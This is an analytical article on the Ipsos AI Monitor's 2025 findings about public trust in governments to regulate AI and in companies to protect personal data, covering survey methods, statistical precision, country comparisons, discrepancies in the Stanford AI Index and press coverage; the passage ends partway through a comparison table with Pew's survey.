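# Trust in governments and companies over AI in the Ipsos AI Monitor

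## What the Ipsos AI Monitor asks and whom it asks

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a yearly survey of what people in about 30 countries think of artificial intelligence. Ipsos, a French market research company, has published it since 2022. In the 2025 edition, 54% of respondents in the average country trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data (Ipsos, 2025). The question about companies is much narrower, since it covers only data protection.

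### The two questions

Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement in a list. The statement about government was "I trust the government of [market] to regulate AI responsibly", with the respondent's own country filled in. The statement about companies was "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". On average, 37% disagreed with the government statement and 42% with the company statement. For each statement, roughly one respondent in ten neither agreed nor disagreed.

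Ipsos compared the two results in its key findings under the heading "More trust governments than companies developing AI". The heading is imprecise because the survey asked about "companies that use artificial intelligence", which include banks and supermarkets as well as developers of AI models. Ipsos also did not ask whether companies would regulate AI well or whether governments would keep personal data safe, so the six-point gap combines differences between institutions and between tasks, which the survey cannot separate. Disagreement with the government statement is also hard to interpret, since a person might expect weak rules or heavy-handed ones, or might distrust the current government on everything.

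### Which edition asked what

The company question has a longer history than the government one.

| Edition | Countries | Fieldwork | Question about companies | Government trust question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 | November–December 2021 | Trust in companies that use AI compared with other companies | No |
| 2023 | 31 | May–June 2023 | Protection of personal data | No |
| 2024 | 32 | April–May 2024 | Protection of personal data | No |
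| 2025 | 30 | March–April 2025 | Protection of personal data | Yes |

A fifth edition followed in 2026, covering 32 countries. Its published report, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), has no result for the government trust question. The 54% is therefore a single reading and can't show a trend. Ipsos may have asked the question in other years without publishing the answers.

The 2022 edition, a survey for the World Economic Forum, asked a different question about companies from the one used in the later series. The press release *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (Ipsos, 2022) reports that 50% trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies. Because this is a comparison, someone who trusts no company at all could honestly agree, while someone who trusts business in general but is wary of AI could not. The series starts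 with the 2023 edition, which introduced the question about personal data. Ipsos (2024) printed the 2023 results for that question beside the new ones for every country except China and Switzerland, which had no 2023 figures. The 2023 average was also 50%, but because the questions differ, the matching figures do not show that trust was unchanged between 2022 and 2023.

In 2024 the chapter on trust had three statements: the one about companies and personal data, one about trusting AI not to discriminate, and one about trusting people not to. Ipsos added the government statement in 2025 to help explain why English-speaking countries had shown much more nervousness about AI than excitement. It had already found that the median age of a country's population did not account for such differences, so it added questions to explore other theories, including the theory that people are nervous where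 they do not trust the state to regulate AI. In its introduction to the results, Ipsos pointed to the United States, where only 31% trusted the government to regulate AI and 64% said AI products made them nervous. It also noted that many of the most excited countries had high trust in government regulation.

The country figures support the second observation far better than the first. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government regulation and nervousness is about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Japan, which is low on both, pulls the correlation upward, but leaving it out only brings the figure to about −0.15. Singapore has the highest trust and is more nervous than the average country. The correlation between trust and excitement is about 0.7. Whatever the government question measures seems to go with enthusiasm for AI more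 than with a lack of worry, but a correlation between country averages cannot show which leads to the other.

### Who answers

Ipsos runs the survey on Global Advisor, its online polling platform, and in India it also uses a service called IndiaBus. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025 it interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. It aimed for about 2,000 people in Japan, 2,200 in India, 1,000 in each of ten countries (including the United States, Germany and Brazil) and 500 in each of the remaining 18. The minimum age varied from 16 to 21, and nobody over 74 took part outside India.

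The samples represent different kinds of population. Ipsos regards 17 of them as representative of the country's adults under 75, including those from the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Argentina and most of the European countries. In 12 others (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye), the respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population, and Ipsos says the results reflect its more "connected" part. India's sample covers the upper and middle social classes of its cities and larger towns.

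This matters for both trust figures, because the connected samples are mostly the trusting ones. Averaging the country results within each group gives:

| Group of samples, 2025 | Trust government to regulate AI | Trust companies with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| 17 representative samples | 46% | 40% |
| 12 connected samples | 63% | 57% |
| India | 65% | 66% |

Some of that gap is probably real, but some of it may come from who is in the samples. On the older question about companies, Ipsos found that 57% of more affluent respondents and 56% of people with a degree agreed, compared with 45% of those without higher education. If the same holds for the newer questions, a sample that leans towards educated city dwellers will overstate a country's trust. The size of the overstatement is unknown because the people whose answers would reveal it are missing from the sample.

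Ipsos corrects for some imbalances by weighting the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that each sample matches the demographic profile in the latest census as closely as possible. Weighting can give the few older villagers in a sample more influence, but it cannot correct for differences between them and older villagers who never go online. Ipsos does not suggest that weighting makes a sample of internet users representative of the whole country.

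India needs separate handling because Ipsos has changed how it interviews people there. For the 2022 edition it questioned about 500 Indians, all online. In 2024 and again in 2025 it interviewed about 1,800 face to face and 400 online, though the charts for both years describe the whole survey as one of "online adults". In 2026 it went back to an online sample, of about 1,000. People interviewed face to face can differ from people who respond online, both in who they are and in what they will admit, so a change in India's figures between 2025 and 2026 could come from the method alone.

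### What the average averages

The 54% is the mean of 30 national percentages. The published government results add up to 1,609, and dividing by 30 gives 53.6. Every country has the same weight, so Singapore counts for as much as India. Ipsos states that the average is not adjusted for population and "is not intended to suggest a total result". Describing it as "54% of people worldwide" is therefore wrong, both because of this weighting and because Ipsos did not survey every country.

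This kind of average also depends on which countries are included. Removing Singapore, where 81% trust the government to regulate AI, would lower it from 53.6% to 52.7% without any change in opinion. The list of countries varies between editions. The 2022 edition included Russia and Saudi Arabia, and the 2024 edition included China and New Zealand, but the 2025 edition included none of the four.

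### How precise the figures are

Ipsos gives the precision of its online polls as a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. A credibility interval looks like a margin of error but does not rest on the same assumption, that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. Members of online panels volunteer, and people without internet access have no chance of selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters in the United States, therefore states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in online surveys.

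The company made the same point about its own polls in Ipsos' *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling*, a 2012 note that sets out the alternative. The method is Bayesian, which means that the pollster starts with a range of beliefs about the true percentage and updates them with the survey answers. The interval is then the range that holds the true percentage with 95% probability, provided the model is right. In principle the starting beliefs can draw on earlier polls and expert knowledge. For the published intervals, though, Ipsos assumes a starting point at which every percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely, takes the worst case of an even split, and enlarges the result to allow for weighting. For a sample of n people that works out at about

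1.96 × √(1.3 × 0.25 ÷ n)

where 1.3 is the allowance for weighting. With 1,000 people the formula gives 3.5 points, with 500 it gives 5.0, and with 2,000 it gives 2.5. Without the 1.3 it is the textbook margin of error for a random sample. So the credibility interval of an Ipsos poll is in practice the ordinary margin made about 14% wider, and it contains no estimate of the error that comes from asking volunteers.

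Ipsos handles that error with an assumption it calls conditional ignorability, which is that once the pollster has corrected for the known biases, a person's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to their answer. This is a strong assumption for a question about personal data. People who join survey panels have already decided to give a company information about themselves, and they may well be more relaxed than people who don't join about what companies do with it.

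Pollsters argued over this when the intervals first appeared. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), written by a committee of three statisticians, accepted the Bayesian method as sound but warned that opt-in samples are "seldom if ever representative". It said that if the model's assumptions fail, the results can look more accurate than they are, and there is no easy way to check. It also acknowledged that probability polls have problems, because so many people now refuse to take part. Ipsos called the statement fair and, in its reply, *Our Brave New World*, conceded that online surveys suffer from self-selection and miss parts of the population. It said that it reduced these biases by blending several panels with other sources of respondents. The debate was about American election polls, which can be checked against election results. Answers about trust in AI regulation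 can't be checked that way, so the stated intervals are best taken as the minimum uncertainty.

Comparing two results takes one more step, because both are uncertain. For two separate samples the rule of thumb is to square the two intervals, add them and take the square root. The US Census Bureau gives the same rule for comparing its survey estimates: if the difference is larger than that root, it counts as statistically significant. When the intervals are equal, the result is 1.41 times either one, as the political scientist Charles Franklin explains in Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*. For the AI Monitor this means:

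- two samples of 1,000 need to differ by about 5 points,
- a sample of 1,000 and one of 500 by about 6,
- two samples of 500 by about 7.

The rule applies to comparisons of two countries in one edition and of one country across two editions. In a table of 30 countries, one or two comparisons will pass the threshold by chance even if nothing has changed in any of them.

The rule of thumb does not work for comparing figures from the same sample. Franklin gives a separate formula for net agreement, which is the share who agree minus the share who disagree. When about 90% of respondents either agree or disagree and the two sides are close, the interval on the net score is almost twice the usual one, between 6 and 7 points for a sample of 1,000 and between 9 and 10 for a sample of 500. A country's figures for trust in government and trust in companies also come from the same people. If people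 who trust one tend to trust the other, a gap too small to pass the rule of thumb may still be more than chance. The exact threshold depends on individual answers, but the published tables give only totals.

Ipsos gives no interval for the average across countries. Combining the 30 national intervals by the same rule gives one of a little under one point, so chance in drawing the samples is a poor explanation for the difference between 54% and 48%. Averaging across more countries would not reduce a bias that all the online panels share.

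## Trust in governments and companies by country in 2025

The share of people who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. The share who trusted companies with their personal data ranged from 72% in Indonesia to 29% in Sweden. The table gives the results Ipsos published for both questions. The gap is the government figure minus the company figure, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the 13 samples that lean towards urban, educated or affluent people.

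| Country | Trust government to regulate AI | Trust companies with personal data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore* | 81% | 64% | +17 |
| Indonesia* | 76% | 72% | +4 |
| Malaysia* | 73% | 62% | +11 |
| Thailand* | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Chile* | 67% | 50% | +17 |
| Mexico* | 67% | 59% | +8 |
| Colombia* | 66% | 52% | +14 |
| India* | 65% | 66% | −1 |
| Argentina | 61% | 47% | +14 |
| Peru* | 61% | 61% | 0 |
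| Poland | 61% | 51% | +10 |
| South Africa* | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| Spain | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| Switzerland | 55% | 41% | +14 |
| Italy | 50% | 54% | −4 |
| Belgium | 49% | 41% | +8 |
| Germany | 49% | 41% | +8 |
| Ireland* | 49% | 39% | +10 |
| Brazil* | 48% | 47% | +1 |
| Netherlands | 48% | 39% | +9 |
| Türkiye* | 48% | 46% | +2 |
| Australia | 46% | 33% | +13 |
| South Korea | 46% | 39% | +7 |
| Sweden | 46% | 29% | +17 |
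| France | 42% | 31% | +11 |
| Canada | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Great Britain | 39% | 33% | +6 |
| Hungary | 33% | 55% | −22 |
| Japan | 32% | 31% | +1 |
| United States | 31% | 33% | −2 |
| **30-country average** | **54%** | **48%** | **+6** |
| New Zealand (outside the average) | 50% | 39% | +11 |

The four most trusting countries on the government question are all in Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data about AI, also notes the region's lead. Rankings in the middle of the table mean little because the ten countries from Italy down to Sweden are within four points of one another. Two samples of this size need to differ by five to seven points for the difference to be meaningful.

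The New Zealand figures come from a later version of the survey, Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025). Ipsos interviewed 1,002 New Zealanders between 23 and 30 May, about two months after the main fieldwork, and excluded their answers from the global averages. Including them would lower the company average from 48% to 47% and leave the government average at 54%.

### Whether the United States is last

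The United States has the lowest share of respondents who agree, one point below Japan and two below Hungary. Both differences could be due to chance, since with these sample sizes the gap would have to be about four points for Japan and about six for Hungary to suggest a real difference. The ranking also depends on how one counts respondents who took neither side.

| Country | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Net agreement | Agree, among those who took a side |
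|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 11% | 58% | −27 | 35% |
| Hungary | 33% | 8% | 59% | −26 | 36% |
| Japan | 32% | 17% | 51% | −19 | 39% |

The share of respondents who distrust their government over AI is slightly higher in Hungary than in the United States. It is lower in Japan than in either country, even though slightly fewer respondents trust the government in Japan (32%) than in Hungary (33%). This is because 17% of Japanese respondents took neither side, the highest share in any of the 30 countries.

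The United States can safely be described as one of the three lowest of the 30 countries. It is eight points below Great Britain, the fourth lowest, and a gap of about five points would be enough to support that description. The United States is the single lowest only in the rounded figures.

### Governments compared with companies

Ipsos's web summary of the survey, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Carmichael, 2025), describes people as "more likely to trust governments than business on AI". This is more accurate than wording that refers to "companies developing AI", but it still treats two different tasks as one.

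Across the 30 countries, the share of people who trust governments on AI is on average six points higher than the share who trust companies. The government share is higher in 23 countries, the two are equal in Thailand and Peru, and the company share is higher in India, the United States, South Africa, Italy and Hungary. Without Hungary, the average gap would be seven points. The median gap across all 30 countries is eight points.

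Whether a gap in one country is larger than chance would produce is harder to settle than it looks. Because the same people answered both questions, the interval around the gap depends on how many of them answered the two differently:

1.96 × √(1.3 × (s − d²) ÷ n)

Here s is the share of respondents who trust exactly one of the two, d is the gap, n is the sample size and 1.3 is the same allowance for weighting as before. Ipsos has not published s, but in the United States it must be between 2%, if everyone who trusts the government also trusts companies, and 64%, if nobody trusts both. The margin of error on the American gap is therefore between one point and nearly six, so the two-point lead for companies may or may not be real.

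Larger gaps are clear whatever the value of s. Even if every respondent trusted exactly one of the two, the interval would be at most about 10 points in a sample of 500 and 7 in a sample of 1,000. With another point allowed for rounding, governments are clearly ahead in 12 countries: Singapore, Chile, Sweden, Colombia, Argentina, Switzerland, Australia, Malaysia, France, Canada, Belgium and Germany. Companies are clearly ahead only in Hungary. In the other 17 countries, the published totals are not enough to tell which is ahead, although the gaps in Poland and Ireland are almost large enough.

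Hungary's 55% trust in companies is the ninth highest of the 30 countries, well above Germany or the Netherlands, so its low government figure must have to do with the government or with regulation rather than general distrust. Sweden is nearly the reverse, with the lowest trust in companies of the 30 and a government figure in the middle range, where many countries fall. Singapore has the same 17-point gap as Sweden, but a majority there trusts both, so the gap alone is a very poor guide to how much trust a country has.

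### Trust in government and nervousness about AI

Across the 30 countries, trust in government and nervousness about AI are almost uncorrelated, which gives little support to Ipsos's theory that low trust in government makes people nervous about AI. Ipsos charted the two measures but published no correlation coefficients, so those given here are calculated from its rounded country percentages.

The United States fits the theory that low trust goes with nervousness about AI, but Japan has almost the same level of trust and is the least nervous country in the survey, at 29%. India has about twice the American level of trust, yet 65% of Indians are nervous, more than anywhere except Australia.

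A single coefficient for 30 countries also hides a difference between types of sample. Calculating it separately for the representative and the connected samples (India belongs to neither group) gives this:

| Correlation with trust in government to regulate AI | All 30 countries | 17 representative samples | 12 connected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share nervous about AI products | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
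| Share excited about AI products | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share trusting companies with personal data | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share expecting AI to improve the country's economy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Trust and excitement are much less strongly correlated among the representative samples. A fair part of the overall correlation of 0.7 therefore arises because the connected samples tend to be both more trusting and more excited than the representative ones.

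Ipsos's theory does somewhat better on nervousness among the representative samples, where trust and nervousness are negatively correlated, as it predicts. Leaving out Japan takes the correlation to −0.6, but this is weak evidence, since dropping the country that fits worst after seeing the results would improve the fit of almost any theory. Still, people in Poland and Argentina are trusting and fairly calm, while people in Canada and Great Britain are neither, so the survey has not clearly refuted the theory.

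This explanation works poorly, though, for the English-speaking countries that Ipsos wanted to explain. Trust is 31% in the United States, 39% in Great Britain, 40% in Canada, 46% in Australia, 49% in Ireland and 50% in New Zealand, but nervousness ranges only from 61% to 67%. Ireland is as nervous as the United States despite having 18 points more trust, and New Zealand is slightly more nervous than either. Low trust may partly explain American nervousness, but something these countries share seems to matter more. Ipsos nevertheless similarly suggested to New Zealanders that legal protection might help reduce their nervousness.

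### Country averages and individual people

Even a strong correlation between countries would not show that people who distrust the government on AI are more likely to be nervous. In the United States, 64% of people are nervous and 58% distrust the government on AI, but the published totals don't show how many are both. They are consistent with an overlap of anywhere from 22% to 58% of the sample, so distrustful people could make up between about a third and about nine tenths of nervous Americans.

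In Singapore, 81% of people trust the government to regulate AI and 58% are nervous about AI. These add up to 139%, so at least 39% of Singaporeans must be both trusting and nervous. That is at least two thirds of the nervous people, and their nervousness can't be explained simply by a lack of confidence in the regulator. In India, at least 30% are both trusting and nervous.

Only individual answers can show which attitudes occur together in the same people. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared people who were more excited than concerned about AI with people who were more concerned than excited. In 19 countries, the excited group was more likely to trust its own country to regulate AI effectively. The difference was largest in Greece, at 35 percentage points.

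In Japan, one of the 19 countries, 52% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. Worry and distrust therefore go together among Japanese people, even though Japan as a whole has low levels of both worry and trust in Ipsos's figures. Both findings can be true because the reasons Japan differs from other countries need not be the reasons Japanese people differ from one another.

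This result gives some support to Ipsos's theory about individuals. However, the comparison excludes the United States, because Poushter and colleagues asked the two questions of different American samples. The result also does not show which attitude comes first. Distrust of the regulator could make people worry about AI, or people who dislike AI could doubt that anyone will control it. Both attitudes could also follow from politics, since supporters of the governing party in most of the countries were more likely than others to trust their nation to regulate AI.

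### The habit of agreeing

All of Ipsos's trust questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This tendency is more common in some countries than in others, so it can distort a ranking. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports major differences among 26 countries in how people use answer scales, including a tendency in some to pick the middle option. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, calls such differences a substantial threat to the validity of cross-cultural surveys.

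India's results look very much like a case of this. The 2025 edition has 12 agree-or-disagree statements, on topics as different as understanding AI, feeling nervous about it, and trusting other people not to discriminate. Between 65% and 67% of Indians agreed with each statement, while agreement among Americans ranged from 31% to 79%. Ipsos's press release for India, *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025), treats it as a paradox that Indians are excited and nervous in equal measure. A simpler explanation is that about two thirds of the sample tended to agree with whatever they heard or read. Most of the Indian interviews took place face to face, which may have added to this tendency. India's 65% for the government is therefore weak evidence that Indians trust it.

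Japan shows the opposite tendency. Of the 30 countries, it had the smallest share of people who agreed that AI makes them nervous, that they understand it, and that companies should disclose their use of it. When Ipsos asked whether various uses of AI in marketing would make people trust a brand more, less or the same, 56% to 60% of Japanese respondents chose "the same", the highest share of any country. A reluctance to agree probably explains part of Japan's low trust in government regulation. That explanation doesn't fit the United States or Hungary, where people agreed readily with other statements but agreed less with the one about trusting the government than with any of the other 11.

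Differences like these would distort the correlations. A country where people agree easily will score high on trust in government, trust in companies and excitement, so these will seem to rise and fall together even if the underlying opinions do not. It will also score high on nervousness. If higher trust really does go with lower nervousness, the habit of agreeing would weaken that negative correlation and could reduce it to zero. The weak result for nervousness may therefore slightly understate the support for Ipsos's theory, and the strong result for excitement may slightly overstate it.

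Acquiescence can't explain everything, however. Indonesians agreed with most of the statements in large numbers, but only 43% said that AI products made them nervous, and 52% disagreed. Subtracting each country's nervous share from its excited share removes any habit of agreeing that affects both equally, and the difference still correlates with trust in government at about 0.55. In the table above, trust most closely matches answers to the question about the economy, which a habit of agreeing is much less likely to affect because the options were "better", "worse" and "the same". Ipsos thought that economic outlook was perhaps the most compelling reason why enthusiasm differs between countries, and trust in government regulation seems to follow it too. In Singapore, 57% expect AI to improve the economy, compared with 23% in Hungary.

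## Changes between editions and the figures in the Stanford AI Index

Only the 2025 edition of the AI Monitor has a published result for trust in governments, so the editions cannot show a trend in it. The published average for trust in companies to protect personal data has changed little: 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Ipsos may have measured trust in governments a second time in some countries. Its national offices publish their own versions of the survey, as the New Zealand office did in 2025, and Ipsos (2026) also issued the latest report in Spanish. A repeat in one country would show a change in that country only.

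The company series is a poor substitute for data on trust in governments. The correlation of 0.8 between the two compares countries in a single year, so it does not show that they rise and fall together within a country. For example, Hungarian trust in companies fell from 64% to 55% between 2024 and 2025, but that does not show whether trust in the Hungarian government also fell.

### The company average in a constant set of countries

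The averages below include only countries with comparable results in both years, so changes in the list of countries do not affect them. They are calculated from rounded national percentages.

| Comparison | Published averages | Countries in both years | Average in those countries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 50% to 47% | 30 | 49.4% to 47.0% | −2.4 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 47% to 48% | 30 | 47.2% to 47.5% | +0.3 |
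| 2025 to 2026 | 48% to 47% | 28 | 47.1% to 45.9% | −1.2 |

Under the rule for comparing two samples, a change in an average like this must be a little over one point before sampling error becomes a poor explanation for it. The fall in 2024 is about twice that size. The rise in 2025 is far below the threshold, and disagreement also rose by a point, so net agreement was 6 in both years. The fall in 2026 is about at the threshold.

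More than half of the 2024 fall came from four countries. Trust dropped by 11 points in Brazil and Türkiye, 10 in Poland and 9 in Malaysia, while the average for the other 26 countries fell by only 1.2 points. In 2025, trust in Malaysia rose to 62%, slightly above its 2023 level, and Poland recovered about half of its loss, but Brazil and Türkiye stayed close to their 2024 figures.

The 2024 fall also came mainly from young people. Ipsos found that agreement fell from 55% to 49% among Generation Z, the youngest group in the survey, but rose from 42% to 43% among baby boomers, narrowing the gap between them from 13 points to 6. These figures combine all the countries, so they do not show whether young people became less trusting everywhere or mainly in places like Brazil and Türkiye.

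The 2026 fall in trust in companies is even more concentrated. Indonesia and Singapore lost 26 points between them, out of a total of about 34 for all 28 countries. The average for the other 26 countries fell by only about 0.3 points, so it would be misleading to describe the change as a slight worldwide fall.

Two high scores hide some of this in the published 2026 average. In India, 74% trusted companies with their data, and in China 73% did, which together raises the average by nearly two points. China was not in the 2025 edition. India's score rose eight points from 66% in 2025, but the rise may come from the return to online interviews.

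### Countries where trust in companies changed

The largest national changes between 2025 and 2026 look different once the earlier editions are set beside them.

| Trust companies with personal data | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 68% | 66% | 72% | 58% |
| Singapore | 54% | 56% | 64% | 52% |
| Italy | 59% | 58% | 54% | 61% |
| India | 64% | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| China | no result | 66% | no result | 73% |

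Indonesia's fall of 14 points and Singapore's of 12 are well over the 7 points needed for a statistically significant difference between two samples of 500. Italy's rise of 7 points is over the 5 needed for two samples of 1,000. Each of the three would count as a real change if it were the only comparison made.

But with 28 comparisons, the probability that at least one country would pass even if opinion had not changed anywhere is about three in four. Reducing that probability to 5% requires a stricter threshold of about 11 points for samples of 500 and 8 points for samples of 1,000. Indonesia passes it comfortably, Singapore passes narrowly, and Italy does not pass. Italy's 61% in 2026 is also close to its 59% in 2023.

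Singapore's fall also brought it back to about where it had been in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that 2025 was the unusual year. In Ipsos's 2025 results, Singaporeans' trust in companies was up 8 points from the year before, their trust in AI not to discriminate was up 10, and their trust in other people not to discriminate was up 12. Singaporeans may have briefly become more trusting, but it seems at least as likely that the online panels supplied a different mix of people that year.

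The respondents who answered the government trust question also answered the questions repeated from earlier editions. Singapore's sample was unusually trusting on every repeated question, so the true figure for trust in government could well be lower than the 81% recorded. Indonesia came second on the government question with 76%, and its trust in companies had also just reached its highest level. That trust later fell well below the earlier results, so a change in opinion is easier to believe there. Only a repeat of the government question would settle either case.

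Gradual changes are often more convincing than jumps, because one odd sample would not produce them. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in companies fell in two successive editions in Sweden (39%, 35%, 29%), the Netherlands (47%, 44%, 39%) and Great Britain (42%, 41%, 33%). All three falls over the two years are larger than chance would normally produce, and Great Britain's also passes the stricter test. In the United States, trust barely changed over the same period (32%, 33%, 33%).

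### How the Stanford AI Index uses the survey

Many readers come across the Ipsos results in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The Index collects data on AI research, the economy, policy, public opinion and other subjects, and takes its public opinion figures from other organisations' surveys. The 2026 edition came out on 13 April, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026).

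The 2025 edition of the AI Index appeared too early to include the government trust question. Its chapter *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025) highlighted the drop in trust in companies from 50% to 47%, under the heading "Skepticism about the ethical conduct of AI companies is growing". The drop holds up, since the constant set of countries shows nearly the same fall. But the heading goes further than the question, which covered all companies that use AI and only their handling of personal data.

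Capstick also reported that concern about the privacy of personal data seemed strongest in Japan and Canada. These countries had the smallest shares of people who agreed in 2024, at 27% and 28% respectively. Canada also had the largest share who disagreed, at 58%. The description fits Japan less well, because only 48% disagreed there, a smaller share than in seven other countries, and 26% took neither side.

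Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reproduces the 2025 AI Monitor's full ranking of countries by trust in their government over AI. All 30 national figures and the 54% average match those Ipsos published, though the chart labels the average "Global" where Ipsos wrote "30-country average". The chapter's highlights include the American result, the lowest trust "of any country surveyed, at 31%". The interviews were a year old by then, and their dates appear in the chapter but not in the highlight.

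The highlight also leaves out the near-tie with Japan and Hungary. The Index's passage on the government ranking lacks a caution about sampling that Stanford HAI gives for a different survey, on AI at work. There, Stanford HAI warns that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the population. Much the same is true of the Ipsos samples behind the high government figures in Southeast Asia.

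### Where the Index and Ipsos disagree

Some of the Index's averages differ from those in the Ipsos report. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that Ipsos supplied data for China in 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's published reports. Adding one country to 30 should move an average only slightly, and for most statements the difference is no more than a point.

| Average share who agree, 2025 | Ipsos | AI Index |
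|---|---|---|
| Trust government to regulate AI | 54% | 54% |
| Trust companies with personal data | 48% | 48% |
| Trust AI not to discriminate | 54% | 55% |
| Excited about AI products | 52% | 53% |
| Nervous about AI products | 53% | 52% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 56% | 59% |
| Trust people not to discriminate | 45% | 55% |

The small differences are consistent with the effect of including China, which in 2024 was the most excited country in the survey and the second least nervous. Including it would raise the excitement figure and lower the nervousness figure. The government figures need no adjustment because the Index's chart for that question excludes China.

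Adding China to the average cannot account for the figures in the last two rows. On benefits and drawbacks, the 30 national percentages in the Ipsos report add up to 1,679. An average of 59% across 31 countries requires a total of about 1,829, so China's figure would have to be 150%. Even if the 59% was rounded up from 58.5%, China's figure would have to be about 135%. On trust in other people, it would have to be more than 300%.

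The Index's figures for these two statements are therefore almost certainly wrong, unless Stanford HAI calculated them in a way it does not describe. The 55% for trust in people could be a simple slip, since it differs from Ipsos's 45% by one digit. The error matters because Ipsos reported that people trusted AI more than other people not to discriminate, by 54% to 45%, and the Index's chart does not show that difference.

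Stanford HAI based its first highlight on the 59% figure. Under the heading "AI optimism is rising, but so is anxiety", it reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose four points, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The published Ipsos averages rose one point. In the 30 countries that took part in both years, the share rose about 1.6 points, from 54.4% to 56.0%. So optimism probably did rise, but by less than half as much as the Index reports.

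The chapter also gives inconsistent figures for the rise in nervousness. It reports an increase of two points to 52% in one place and an increase of three points in another. The three-point increase matches Ipsos's published averages of 50% and 53%.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the Index's web page for the chapter, corrects at least one other figure. The share of American working hours that experts expect AI to assist by 2030 is 80% in the chapter's highlights but 18% on the page. The 59% was still there in November 2026. The page also introduces an error in Singapore's figure for trust in government, which is 91% in the chart's text description for screen readers but correctly 81% in the highlight directly above it.

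Anyone quoting the AI Monitor is therefore better off using the Ipsos reports. The Index has the right averages for trust in governments and trust in companies, but a reader of the Index alone could not know which of its figures to rely on.

### The 31% in the press

News coverage of the Index in April 2026 repeated the American result widely, and its meaning changed as it spread. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* stayed close to the Index's highlight, reporting that the United States had the lowest trust in its government on AI "of any country surveyed". In The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, the country "ranks dead last", a strong phrase for a one-point difference from Japan. The Decoder credited the result to "the Stanford report", where its writer found it, but readers would need to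 know that the survey was Ipsos's to check the question or the sample.

Other outlets presented the figure as a trend. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only 31% of Americans "now" trusted their government to regulate AI properly, and cited this as evidence that public trust in AI had reached "a new low". There was no earlier figure to compare it with. Trust in a government to regulate AI is also different from trust in AI, and the Ipsos questions that had also been asked in earlier years showed no new low in 2025. Average trust in companies with personal data was one percentage point higher than in 2024, and trust in AI not to discriminate was unchanged at 54%.

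The South Korean outlet Digital Today also described trust as falling to a record low. It made a different mistake when it ranked the United States second-lowest, after China at 27%, and contrasted both with 53% of citizens in the European Union. The figures for China and the EU come from a Pew Research Center survey, which the Index discusses beside the Ipsos ranking. They are the median shares, across 25 countries, of people who trust China or the EU to regulate AI. The 27% therefore mostly reflects foreign opinion of China. It doesn't measure how many Chinese people trust their own government, a question for which Ipsos has published no result.

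## What other surveys find about who is trusted to govern AI

The survey closest to Ipsos's on this subject, by the Pew Research Center in early 2025, found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The similarity to Ipsos's 54% is a coincidence. In the 21 countries that both organisations covered, the average is 56% in Pew's survey and 49% in Ipsos's, and the figures for individual countries differ by up to 28 points.

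### Pew's question and results

Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust at all", or say they were not sure. Pew Research Center counts the first two answers as trust, and most people it counts this way answered "some". Across the countries in Pew's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), the median share with a lot of trust in their own country is 17%.

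Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It interviewed them by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. The 3,605 American respondents came from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult had a chance of selection. Ipsos surveys online volunteers, a method that leaves out adults who don't sign up.

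Trust was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%) and Argentina (33%). The United States, at 44%, was sixth from the bottom. The table compares the 21 countries the surveys have in common.

| Country | Pew: trust own country | Ipsos: trust government | Difference | Pew's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64% | 40% | +24 | Telephone |
| India | 89% | 65% | +24 | Face to face |
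| Hungary | 56% | 33% | +23 | Telephone |
| Germany | 70% | 49% | +21 | Telephone |
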